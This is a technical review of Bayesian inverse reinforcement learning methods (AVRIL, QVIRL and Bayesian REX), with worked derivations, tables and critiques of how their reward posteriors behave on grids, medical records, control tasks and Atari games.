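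The penalty constrains the overall level of the Q-network's scores, which plain imitation does not, because a classifier's scores for the actions in a state can all rise or fall by the same amount without changing its predictions. Suppose the recorded action scores 3 in one state and the next recorded action scores 10. At γ = 0.9, the implied reward for the first step is 3 − 9 = −6, which has a penalty of 18. Subtracting 7 from every score in the second state leaves all predictions the same but raises the implied reward to 0.3 and lowers the penalty to 0.045. The penalty thus favours scores that behave like Q-values with small rewards. Piot and colleagues had used a similar penalty in 2014, without a distribution over rewards.

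The proposition's assumption is stronger than what the objective enforces, however. The third term asks only that the implied reward be probable under q, not that it equal the mean. If the encoder can set its mean freely at a step, the best choice is

μ = implied reward × λ / (λ + v)

so the mean always lies closer to zero than the implied reward. Substituting this back into the objective gives a penalty of ½ × λ/(λ + v) times the implied reward squared. (This derivation is original, as are the calculations for the one-decision example below.) With λ = 0.1 and a variance near 1, the penalty has less than a tenth of the strength that the proposition gives it. The proposition becomes accurate when the variance is small compared with λ, but then AVRIL claims to know the reward very precisely.

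### AVRIL on the one-decision example

In the one-decision example, the episode ends after "go", so the implied reward is simply the Q-value of "go". Call it x. The Q-value of "stop" is fixed at 0. With β = 2, a standard normal prior and one observation of "go", AVRIL maximises

log sigmoid(2x) − ½(μ² + v − 1 − log v) + λ · log N(x; μ, v)

where N(x; μ, v) is the normal density at x. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives

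- μ = 2 · sigmoid(−2x)
- x = μ · (1 + v/λ)
- v = (1 − λ) / (1 − μ²/λ)

For λ between 0 and 1, these equations have exactly one solution, which is the maximum.

| | Mean of r | Standard deviation | Probability that r is negative | Q-value of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.61 | 0.80 | 22% | same as r |
| Ordinary Gaussian variational inference | 0.60 | 0.79 | 22% | same as r |
| AVRIL, λ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 45% | 1.38 |
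| AVRIL, λ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 34% | 0.79 |
| AVRIL, λ = 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.56 |

These figures are not from a published paper, but readers can easily check them by substituting them into the equations. For example, at λ = 0.5 the mean is 0.342 and the variance is 0.653, to three decimal places. The second equation then gives x = 0.342 × (1 + 0.653/0.5) = 0.789, the first gives a mean of 2 · sigmoid(−1.578) = 0.342, and the third gives a variance of 0.5/(1 − 0.234) = 0.653.

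Ordinary variational inference is almost exact here, so the normal distribution does not cause AVRIL's errors. At λ = 0.1, the Q-network's value for "go" is 1.38, while the encoder's average reward is only 0.12. The encoder's standard deviation is slightly larger than the prior's, because its distribution widens to cover the Q-network's value. At λ = 0.9, the two networks' estimates nearly match, but the standard deviation is less than half of what it should be.

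At λ = 0.5, the standard deviation is almost right by coincidence, but the mean is still only a little over half the correct value. No choice of λ corrects the mean, because x is always greater than μ, and so the first equation keeps the mean below 0.52, the most probable reward under the exact posterior. AVRIL's mean approaches this value as λ approaches 1, while its standard deviation goes to zero.

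In ordinary variational inference, the variance is 1/(1 + c), where c is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the data distinguish between rewards. Here c is about 0.60, so the variance is about 0.63. AVRIL's equation for the variance v has no curvature term. The demonstrations affect v only through the mean, and v is determined mostly by λ.

The objective has no maximum when λ > 1. If the mean matches the implied reward, shrinking the variance v lowers the prior term by ½ log(1/v) but raises the consistency term by λ times as much, so an optimiser could increase the objective forever by making v smaller. When λ = 1, the objective stays finite, but the variance still shrinks to zero.

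Chan and van der Schaar's original constraint doesn't have this problem, since it has a solution with positive variance for any threshold ε. In the example, every such solution corresponds to some λ below 1, so a λ above 1 does not correspond to a stricter version of that constraint.

### What happens with more data

A second difficulty appears when the observer sees "go" ten times instead of once. The exact posterior then has mean 1.49 and standard deviation 0.57, but AVRIL's approximate posterior doesn't change. AVRIL's objective, as Chan and van der Schaar write it, adds the prior and consistency terms once per recorded step, along with the likelihood. Ten identical steps therefore multiply the whole objective by ten, which leaves its maximum in the same place. Bayes' rule counts the prior only once, so evidence accumulates.

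Counting the prior term once per state and action would cause a different problem, because the consistency term would still grow with every step. Its effective weight after n observations would be nλ. With λ = 0.1, the objective would no longer have a maximum after eleven observations.

Real demonstrations are less uniform than this. When the next state is random, the implied reward varies between visits to the same state, so the encoder can't match every value with a tiny variance. This prevents a complete collapse, but the resulting spread partly reflects randomness in the environment rather than uncertainty about the demonstrator's goals.

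### Sensitivity to λ on a small grid

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on λ in a problem with several steps, set on a grid of nine tiles. A goal in the top right corner has a reward of 100, and an obstacle next to it has a reward of −30. The demonstrator starts in the top left corner and reaches the goal five times through the middle tile. The prior for each tile's reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 66.

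Bajgar and colleagues (2024) modified AVRIL for this test because the original updates only the rewards of states that appear in the demonstrations. As a result, on an earlier grid, it had rated an obstacle that the demonstrator always avoided no worse than most other tiles. The modified version uses the known transition probabilities to compute the implied reward for every state and action, with the best next action in place of the recorded one. It also applies the prior and consistency terms to every state and action.

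| λ | Result on the nine-tile grid |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The distribution essentially returns to the prior |
| 0.2 | Five of nine standard deviations fall below 0.2, where samples from the exact posterior give 40 to 64 |
| 0.5 | Eight of nine standard deviations fall below 0.001 |

So a fivefold change in λ takes AVRIL from learning almost nothing to near certainty. Bajgar and colleagues complain that the original paper gives no guidance on choosing λ. A user without exact samples would have no obvious way to find a good value. Held-out demonstrations can show whether the Q-network predicts actions well, but it can predict them well even when the encoder's variances are badly wrong.

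The two extremes match the one-decision example, where AVRIL also returns to the prior as λ approaches 0 and collapses when λ is large. But the collapse comes earlier on the grid, at λ = 0.5 instead of 1. Because the rewards depend only on the tile, the program may have counted the prior term once per tile but the consistency term once for each of the five actions. The effective weights would then be 0.5, 1 and 2.5. This is only a guess, but the paper describes both terms as covering all states and actions.

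A misprint or a programming error is another possibility. The consistency term in the paper's appendix sums probability densities, whereas the original objective sums their logarithms. If the program also summed densities, the objective would have no maximum for any positive λ, because a density grows much faster than its logarithm as the variance shrinks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this implementation is fragile, but its values of λ may not apply to other implementations.

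The Q-values on the grid also stayed very close to zero, although they predicted the demonstrator's actions well. Under the Boltzmann likelihood with β = 1, a Q-value gap of 5 between two actions already makes the better one more than 99% likely, so larger rewards barely improve the fit, while the prior term pulls them down. AVRIL therefore fits the behaviour with small rewards. The exact posterior also includes the many larger rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, and these shift its mean and widen it.

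### The original tests of the policy

Most of Chan and van der Schaar's own experiments (2021) measure how well the Q-network imitates the demonstrator. The main one uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records that lists each patient's condition and treatments at one-day intervals. AVRIL predicts whether doctors put the patient on a ventilator in one task and, in a second task with four possible actions, predicts their decisions about both ventilation and antibiotics. The records contain no reward, so each method is scored by how often its choices match the doctors' in records left out of training.

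| Accuracy | Ventilator | Ventilator and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.700 |
| Energy-based distribution matching | 0.882 | 0.716 |
| Policy retrained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.718 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.754 |

Behavioural cloning is a plain classifier that copies the recorded actions, and energy-based distribution matching was the strongest of the five rival methods. On the ventilator task, AVRIL's lead is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.011 that Chan and van der Schaar report for the score of energy-based distribution matching. On the four-action task, its lead of 0.038 is several times the reported uncertainties. These results show that AVRIL's penalty helps a classifier predict what doctors do, but the scores don't measure whether its choices would be better for patients.

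The other tests used CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, the same simulations as in the ValueWalk experiments. The demonstrators were agents already trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. Each method received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories, thinned to every 20th step for CartPole and Acrobot and every 5th step for LunarLander. Chan and van der Schaar then ran the learned policy for 300 episodes and repeated the procedure ten times with different demonstrations.

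AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level on all three tasks, though it sometimes needed more trajectories than specialised imitation methods. As with the medical records, this is evidence about the Q-network and not about the encoder's variances, which play no part in choosing actions. A run could score just as well if the standard deviations were wrong by a factor of ten.

### The original tests of the reward

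Retraining a policy comes closer to testing the reward. Chan and van der Schaar trained a new Q-network on the reward that AVRIL had inferred from the medical records. The new policy matched the doctors' ventilator decisions about as often as behavioural cloning did, and slightly outperformed it on the four-action task. The inferred reward evidently contains useful information about the doctors' decisions. But the retrained policy was less accurate than AVRIL's own Q-network on both tasks, and the test does not assess the posterior's spread.

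For an otherwise average patient, the inferred reward for ventilation rises sharply as blood oxygen falls below the average for intensive care. In a simpler version, with a linear reward that depends only on the patient's state, blood pressure has the largest weight. Both results are medically plausible, but there is no true reward to compare them with.

Only one of the original experiments examines the uncertainty itself. It uses a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner tile and 0 everywhere else. Chan and van der Schaar plotted the encoder's means and standard deviations next to a map of how often the demonstrator visited each tile. They observe that the standard deviations tend to be high where the demonstrator rarely went and low where it often did.

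The printed maps partly support this. Most tiles with few or no visits have a standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.0 on the map's scale, while the much-visited left edge is at or near 0. But the goal, the most visited tile, has a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is correctly highest at the goal, but two tiles with no reward have means that are 0.8 and 0.5 of the goal's value. The standard deviations at those two tiles are fairly high, which would give a cautious reader some warning.

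High values at unvisited tiles are weak evidence that AVRIL measures uncertainty. On this grid, the encoder is a table with separate entries for each tile, and the original AVRIL never updates the entries for tiles outside the demonstrations, so their standard deviations stay at their initial values. The maps are also rescaled, so they show where the standard deviation is relatively large but not whether it has the right size. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) later checked the size against samples from the exact posterior on 100 random 8-by-8 grids and found AVRIL overconfident.

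## Variational inference over the Q-values themselves

AVRIL trains a single Q-function, which makes it fast but also makes its reward posterior unreliable. Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, instead fits a distribution over Q-values. It then computes rewards from the Q-values with the inverse Bellman operator, as ValueWalk does, so it needs neither a planner nor a second network.

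This approach requires approximations for three reasons. The inverse Bellman operator contains a maximum, and the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. The Boltzmann likelihood has no exact formula when the Q-values are uncertain. In a continuous problem, it is impossible to compare the rewards with the prior at every state.

### One training step

QVIRL's main component is a neural network called the encoder. For any state and action, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with an embedding, a short list of numbers (four in the experiments). A kernel, a function that measures similarity, turns the distance between two embeddings into a correlation between their Q-values. The correlation is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

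A training step on a batch of recorded moves goes like this:

1. Run the encoder on every action in the current states and the next states.
2. Multiply the standard deviations by the kernel's correlations to get the covariances. The Q-values now have a joint normal distribution.
3. Compute the probability of each demonstrated action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values.
4. Approximate the distribution of the highest Q-value in each next state by a normal distribution.
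5. Subtract γ times that value from the current Q-value. This gives a joint normal distribution over the rewards.
6. Measure the KL divergence between this distribution and the prior, combine it with the result of step 3, and adjust the encoder to improve the total.

On a small grid, QVIRL can store the means and covariances in a table instead of using an encoder. If the rewards depend only on the state, it models state values, as ValueWalk does.

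The encoder itself has only one setting of its weights. All the uncertainty is in the distribution that it outputs.

### Why the Q-values need correlations

Because the Boltzmann likelihood ignores constant shifts in a state's Q-values, demonstrations can show that one action is better than another without showing how good either of them is. Suppose that each of two Q-values has a standard deviation of 10. If they are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 14.1, and the model can't say which action is better. At a correlation of 0.995, the difference has a standard deviation of 1. (The worked figures here and in the examples below are original calculations.)

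The Bellman equation also links the Q-values along a trajectory. If the value of the next state goes up, so does the Q-value of the action that leads there. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 10 and γ is 0.9. The implied reward then has a standard deviation of 13.5 if the two are independent, but only 1.7 if their correlation is 0.99. A model without correlations can therefore give a reward a small standard deviation only if the Q-values that determine it have small standard deviations too.

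Bajgar and colleagues use a radial-basis kernel, which can only produce positive correlations, but some exact posteriors have negative ones. Suppose the demonstrator's preferred action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A high value in one state is enough to explain the choice, so learning that one is valuable should lower the estimate for the other. The encoder can't represent this negative correlation, but the table version can because its covariance matrix is unrestricted.

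### The best of several uncertain actions

For two jointly normal variables A and B, the mean and variance of the larger one have exact formulas. Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, credits them to a 1961 paper by Clark. Let ω be the standard deviation of A − B, and let ν be the difference between the two means divided by ω. Then

mean = μ_A · Φ(ν) + μ_B · Φ(−ν) + ω · φ(ν)

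variance = (μ_A² + σ_A²) · Φ(ν) + (μ_B² + σ_B²) · Φ(−ν) + (μ_A + μ_B) · ω · φ(ν) − mean²

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability.

If two independent Q-values each have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, then ω is √2, or 1.414, and ν is 0, so Φ is 0.5 and φ is 0.399. The mean of their maximum is 1 + 1.414 × 0.399 = 1.564. Its second moment is 3.128, so its variance is 3.128 − 1.564² = 0.68. The mean is above 1 because the agent will take whichever action turns out to be better.

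A simpler rule uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which here has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. This understates the value of the next state and so overstates the reward for the preceding action. If that action has a mean Q-value of 2 and γ is 0.9, the simpler rule gives an average reward of 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.10, while Clark's formula gives 2 − 0.9 × 1.56 = 0.59.

The gap shrinks quickly when one action is clearly better. With means of 1 and 4, the maximum has a mean of 4.009, so the simpler rule is almost exact. The gap also shrinks when the Q-values are correlated. Two Q-values with mean 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have a maximum with mean 1.18. Bajgar and colleagues tested the simpler rule on a grid of nine tiles and found an error in only two of the rewards, both at places where the best next action was uncertain. They recommend starting with this rule when implementing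 QVIRL and refining it later with Clark's formula, which they use for their main results.

With three or more actions, QVIRL takes the maximum of the first two Q-values, treats it as normal, takes the maximum of that and the third, and so on. The result is no longer exact, but the error is small. For three independent Q-values with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the procedure gives a mean of 1.848 and a variance of 0.55, against true values of 1.846 and 0.56. The result can also depend on the order of the actions. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) applies the same procedure to maps of terrain height, where changing the order typically moved the mean by less than 0.1% and the standard deviation by less than 0.35%.

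To produce a joint distribution over rewards, step 5 also needs the covariance between the maximum and every other Q-value. Only when computing these covariances, QVIRL treats the maximum as a weighted average of the Q-values in the state, with larger weights on actions that are more likely to be best. In the example with two equal actions, each weight is one half. The average would have a variance of only 0.5, so QVIRL keeps Clark's 0.68 as the variance of the maximum.

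### The probability of an action under uncertain Q-values

Step 3 needs the average of the Boltzmann formula over normally distributed Q-values. With two actions, a and b, QVIRL uses

P(a) ≈ sigmoid( β · (μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + (3/π²) · β² · ω²) )

where ω is again the standard deviation of the difference. Uncertainty increases the denominator and so pulls the probability towards one half.

Suppose β is 2 and the Q-values differ by 1 on average. If the difference is known exactly, the better action has probability 0.88. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 0.79, and numerical integration gives 0.78. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (Lu, Ie and Sha, 2020) mentions π/8 as an alternative to the constant 3/π², and π/8 is slightly more accurate in this example.

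QVIRL takes its version for more actions from Lu and colleagues, who note that the main steps had already appeared in Daunizeau's *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017). It compares the chosen action with each of the others separately and then combines the results:

P(a) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp( −β · (μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + (3/π²) · β² · ω_ab²) )

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) identifies three sources of error in a simpler variant: averaging each pairwise comparison separately, using the two-action formula, and ignoring the uncertainty about the other actions. QVIRL avoids the third because its ω_ab includes both variances and the covariance. The probabilities may still not add up to 1. Lu and colleagues rescale them, but QVIRL's formula as printed does not. The discrepancy is probably minor. For three actions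 with mean Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, a standard deviation of 2 on the first only, and β = 1, the total is 0.998.

Bajgar and colleagues checked the two-action case against 10,000 random samples and judged the formula reasonably good, although it became less accurate as the correlation fell. They also tried training QVIRL with random samples instead of the formula. Training became unstable and produced worse policies, but the researchers did not tune this version extensively because it was so slow.

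### A loss that resembles the ELBO

QVIRL minimises

KL(reward distribution ‖ prior) − Σ log P(a | s)

where P(a | s) is the averaged probability from step 3. This looks like the ELBO with its sign reversed, and Bajgar and colleagues call it "ELBO-like". The ELBO, however, contains the average of the log-likelihood, while QVIRL uses the log of the average likelihood.

The order changes the penalty for spreading out the distribution. In the one-decision example, ordinary variational inference fits a normal distribution with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.79. The penalty for that distribution is 0.21 in the ELBO but only 0.10 in QVIRL's loss.

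The next table shows the effect on QVIRL's answer, using the same prior as before and β = 2. Each entry gives the mean of r followed by its standard deviation.

| Observed choices | Exact posterior | QVIRL's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One "go" | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.47, 0.94 |
| Ten "go" | 1.49, 0.57 | 1.42, 0.61 |
| Five "go", five "stop" | 0, 0.31 | 0, 1.00 |

After one observation, QVIRL's distribution moves and narrows too little. It gives a 31% probability that r is negative, compared with 22% under the exact posterior. Ordinary Gaussian variational inference got this example almost exactly right, so the error comes from QVIRL's loss rather than its use of a normal distribution. With ten choices of "go", QVIRL's distribution is close to the exact posterior, whereas AVRIL's doesn't change.

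The last row, where the agent picks "go" half the time, is more worrying. Such an agent is probably close to indifferent, so r should be close to 0. The exact posterior narrows around 0, and its standard deviation is only 0.03 after 500 choices of each kind. But minimising QVIRL's loss returns the prior, however many evenly split choices the agent makes. Any distribution centred on 0 gives "go" an averaged probability of one half, so the data term is the same whether the reward is known to be 0 or entirely unknown. That leaves the KL term, which is smallest at the prior.

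In effect, the loss assumes that the demonstrator draws new Q-values before every choice, whereas Bayes' rule treats the Q-values as fixed but unknown, so repeated choices can reduce uncertainty about them.

QVIRL's close match to exact samples on small random grids is weak evidence about this problem. Those demonstrations had at most 25 steps on 64 tiles, so the demonstrator seldom chose an action on the same tile twice. The effect should be larger in long recordings where several actions are nearly tied.

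Correcting the loss might not require random sampling. Daunizeau also describes an approximation to the average of the log-softmax, the term the ELBO needs. It takes the log-likelihood at the mean and subtracts half the curvature times the variance. For the normal distribution above, this gives −0.49, while the true value is −0.47.

### The weight on the prior

Bajgar and colleagues criticise AVRIL for its sensitivity to λ and write that "QVIRL has no such hyperparameter". This is true on a grid, where QVIRL compares all the rewards with the prior together and counts the KL term only once, as Bayes' rule requires.

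In a continuous problem, the program can compare rewards with the prior only at the states in the current batch. The divergence over a batch differs from the divergence over the whole reward function, and Bayes' rule doesn't provide a way to convert one into the other. The continuous loss therefore divides the KL term by the number of points and multiplies it by a weight, which the paper's appendix also calls λ. The appendix says that this "unfortunately introduces the hyperparameter". So the claim fails for the continuous version, the one meant for large problems.

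QVIRL's weight sets the strength of the prior relative to the demonstrations, whereas AVRIL's λ ties the Q-network to a separate reward encoder. Cutting QVIRL's weight to a tenth has the same effect as repeating every demonstrated action ten times. In the one-decision example, that would move the mean from 0.47 to 1.42 and the standard deviation from 0.94 to 0.61. AVRIL's distribution collapses to a point at λ = 1. QVIRL's keeps some width at any positive weight, but that width still depends partly on the weight the user chooses.

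Bajgar and colleagues say QVIRL is robust to the balance between the two terms, but they report no experiment that varies λ, and their training details don't give the value they used. They suggest comparing the rewards with the prior at representative points that the program adjusts during training. This could preserve the balance set by Bayes' rule, but they note that covering a high-dimensional space densely enough is difficult.

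The prior's initial standard deviation must also be chosen. For the lander and driving tasks described below, it was set to roughly match the size of the true rewards, and training then adjusted both this value and the prior's smoothness. Someone working with human demonstrations wouldn't know the true rewards, so they would have to guess the scale.

QVIRL also needs a value for β, and the main experiments use the one that generated the demonstrations. In a separate test on grids, Bajgar and colleagues tried four values of β for the demonstrator and four for QVIRL, running each combination 30 times. Assuming a slightly less rational demonstrator did less harm than assuming a more rational one. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when its β was lower than the demonstrator's.

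### Data from places the demonstrator avoided

Uncertainty estimates matter most in states that the demonstrations don't cover. But in QVIRL, as in the continuous version of ValueWalk, the prior directly influences the rewards only at the points used in training. If QVIRL trains on demonstrations alone, a wide distribution in an unvisited state reflects only how the encoder extrapolates.

QVIRL can reduce this problem with auxiliary transitions, which are records of a state, an action and the next state from a source other than the demonstrations. The source may be the current apprentice policy, old recordings of non-experts or random exploration. These transitions enter the KL term but not the likelihood, so their actions don't have to be good. Bajgar and colleagues recommend this setup and say they include results from demonstrations alone mostly for fair comparison with earlier work.

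The recommendation limits where QVIRL can be used as intended. Auxiliary data are easy to collect in a simulator, but in a hospital, AVRIL's main target, they would have to come from existing records, where some treatments may rarely appear.

Auxiliary transitions also don't solve the problem of random outcomes. When QVIRL has only one observed next state, it uses the full variance of that state's value. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states whose values are independent and have variance 1. At γ = 0.9, uncertainty about the average next value should add 0.41 to the variance of the reward, but using a single transition adds 0.81.

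### Lunar Lander and Highway

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with behavioural cloning, AVRIL, IQ-Learn and an ensemble of IQ-Learn models. They included the ensemble to test whether training several ordinary models would give the same benefits as a distribution over Q-values.

In Lunar Lander, the program receives eight numbers that describe the spacecraft and chooses among four engine commands. In Highway, it receives the position and speed of its own car and of the four nearest cars, and it can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The demonstrators were agents that had been trained by reinforcement learning and chose actions by the Boltzmann formula. Each method was run ten times.

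| Task | Trajectories with which all methods reached expert level | QVIRL's result |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 15 | Expert-like returns with fewer trajectories and less variation between runs |
| Highway | 3 | The same |

The paper plots the returns and log-likelihoods for these tasks but doesn't list their values. On held-out demonstrations, QVIRL gave the expert's actions a high likelihood after a single trajectory, while the other methods overfitted at first and caught up later. Its advantage is therefore mostly data efficiency, and it largely disappears when there are many demonstrations. Each run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, while ValueWalk needed hours on its continuous tasks.

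As with AVRIL, high returns don't test the spread of the posterior. A second Lunar Lander experiment comes closer to doing so. QVIRL started with one trajectory, then used its uncertainty to choose which of 100 candidate states the expert should demonstrate from next, for ten steps each time. Bajgar and colleagues tried one selection rule designed to gain information about the reward and another designed to reduce the risk of a poor policy. Both did substantially better than choosing states at random, so the uncertainty evidently reflects some of what the apprentice hasn't learned. That requires the posterior to be wider in the right places, but it could still be too wide or too narrow overall.

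### Pong and Space Invaders

For the two Atari games, the input is a stack of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. A convolutional network processes the frames and is trained jointly with the rest of QVIRL. Every method received 20 demonstration games. The table gives the average score and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in held-out games, each with its standard error.

| | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
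|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| *IQ-Learn* | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

*IQ-Learn* has the higher average score in both games, but its lead over QVIRL is smaller than the combined standard errors. The scores suggest that QVIRL plays about as well as a strong method without a posterior. The Atari comparison leaves out the *IQ-Learn* ensemble, so it doesn't show whether QVIRL would beat an ensemble.

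The log-likelihoods that seem to favour QVIRL strongly aren't directly comparable, because Bajgar and colleagues score QVIRL with the averaged probability from step 3 and the other methods with single Q-values or classifier outputs. Suppose β is 1 and a model rates the expert's action 10 points below the alternative. A single Q-function gives a log-likelihood of −10. With a standard deviation of 10 on the difference, the averaged probability gives −1.94, although the model prefers the same wrong action. Dividing the other methods' action scores by a constant would soften their predictions similarly, and a fairer test would fit that constant on separate data.

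The figures also look poor in absolute terms. They appear to be averages per action, since a total over thousands of moves would be far lower. Both games have six actions, so uniform random guessing would score log(1/6), or −1.79, which is better than every entry in the table. A policy can still play well with such predictions, because it only has to rank a good action first. But the figures are weak evidence that QVIRL's probabilities are well calibrated on images.

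Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on one graphics card. The prior also needed manual work. It compares small patches of the image, movement between frames, overall layout and individual pixels, and Bajgar and colleagues set the weights for these comparisons separately for each game.

The QVIRL paper describes its method as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to demonstrate training from raw pixels, but six years earlier *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) had sampled reward functions for five Atari games, including Space Invaders, from visual demonstrations. The earlier method trains a network to turn the images into 64 features, then freezes the network and uses MCMC to sample only the weights that combine these features into a reward. It infers the reward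 from rankings between trajectories and doesn't use the Boltzmann likelihood of individual actions.

QVIRL's claim holds if "Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning" means inference from demonstrated actions, with the image network and the posterior trained together. It doesn't hold for Bayesian reward learning from images in general, and the QVIRL paper doesn't cite the earlier work. Both methods are also limited because they learn a single set of image features and don't account for uncertainty about them.

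## Learning from ranked trajectories with fixed learned features

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the earlier Atari method from Brown and colleagues, learns from rankings of whole trajectories instead of demonstrated actions, so it doesn't need a planner. Scoring a trajectory under a candidate reward takes only addition, so a laptop can test 100,000 candidates in about five minutes.

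Sampling is this fast partly because the posterior covers only the weight of each feature in the reward. The sampler treats the 64 features that the network extracts from each game screen as correct. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) presented the first version of the method.

### The preference likelihood

For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, the preference likelihood is

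P(τ₁ ranked above τ₂ | R) = exp(β · R(τ₁)) / ( exp(β · R(τ₁)) + exp(β · R(τ₂)) )

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, without discounting. This equals sigmoid(β · (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))), so only the difference between the returns matters. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model. For a set of rankings, the sampler multiplies the probabilities of all the comparisons.

The formula looks like the Boltzmann likelihood, but a Q-value depends on the best the agent could do later, and finding that takes planning. A ranking compares two things that have already happened. In the looped example, where "go" pays 0.4 each time, the Q-value of "go" is 4 because the agent can keep going forever. A recording in which the agent goes once and then stops has a return of only 0.4. At β = 2, the Boltzmann probability of choosing "go" is 0.9997, while the probability of ranking this recording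 above an immediate stop is 0.69. (The small worked examples in this section are original calculations.)

The two likelihoods are the same in the one-decision example, where the episode ends at once. Ranking "go" above "stop" has probability sigmoid(2r), so, with the same prior, the posterior again has mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.80.

Rankings can also distinguish some rewards that the Boltzmann likelihood can't. Potential shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state equally, but it changes the returns of two trajectories by different amounts if they end in different states.

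### How much a ranking teaches

A demonstrated action is evidence against every alternative the demonstrator could have taken, whereas a ranking compares only the trajectories in it. Brown and colleagues measured how much this limitation hurts performance on 100 random grids of 36 tiles with four yes-or-no features. They trained a policy on the posterior mean reward and recorded its loss, the gap between its return and the optimal return under the true reward. They compared the results with those of standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calls a planner during inference.

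| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random trajectories | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Two ranked trajectories give a single comparison, which provides very little information. Ten give 45 comparisons and twenty give 190, and by then correctly ranked random behaviour is as informative as unranked optimal behaviour. In the last row, every comparison pairs an optimal trajectory with a random one. The loss soon stops falling, probably because such comparisons reveal little about the trade-offs between features.

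The standard method's loss stayed near 3 when it received the random trajectories, but this isn't a fair test because the method assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator. A variant that can learn from both good and bad examples reached a loss of 0.84 with 20 demonstrations, still far above the 0.006 of Bayesian REX. These rankings contained no errors, and both methods were given the four features that determined the reward. In Atari games, such features aren't given, so they have to come from the screen.

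### Training the features

The network receives the same kind of four-frame stack as QVIRL. Training adjusts its 64 features to be useful for five tasks at once:

- **Ranking:** predict which of two snippets comes from the higher-ranked demonstration.
- **Inverse dynamics:** predict which action the player took between two successive screens. Paying attention to the player's own movement is enough for this.
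- **Forward dynamics:** predict the next features from the current ones and the action, up to five steps ahead. The features therefore need information about short-term changes.
- **Temporal distance:** predict how many steps separate two screens from the same demonstration, which requires a measure of progress through the game.
- **Reconstruction:** redraw the screen from the features with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and restores it. This discourages the features from dropping parts of the screen.

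All the tasks but the first are self-supervised: the correct answers come from the recordings. Every task except reconstruction uses only one linear layer on top of the features. This encourages features that are informative when combined in a weighted sum, as they are in the reward.

Brown and Niekum had trained their features on rankings alone. For some games, the resulting posterior ranked new policies poorly, and they suspected that the features had overfitted the few rankings available. The 2020 version added the self-supervised tasks to address this, but still trained the features on the same 12 demonstrations that the sampler later used.

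### Sampling the last layer

After training, the program freezes the features φ(s) and discards the task-specific layers. The reward is now a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s), and so is the return:

R(τ) = w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of φ(s) over the trajectory

The feature sum Φ(τ) doesn't depend on w, so the program computes it once for each demonstration and stores it. Suppose two trajectories have feature sums (3, 1) and (1, 2). With weights (0.8, 0.6), their returns are 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0. At β = 1, the probability of ranking the first above the second is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73.

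With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, scoring a proposal takes 768 multiplications plus the comparisons between demonstrations. If the proposal changed the whole network, every frame of every demonstration would have to pass through it again.

The sampler adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight, rescales the vector to length 1, and accepts or rejects it by the same rule as PolicyWalk. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps for each game, discarded the first 5,000, and kept every 20th sample after that, leaving 9,750 weight vectors. They estimate a single sample from the standard method would take more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics card.

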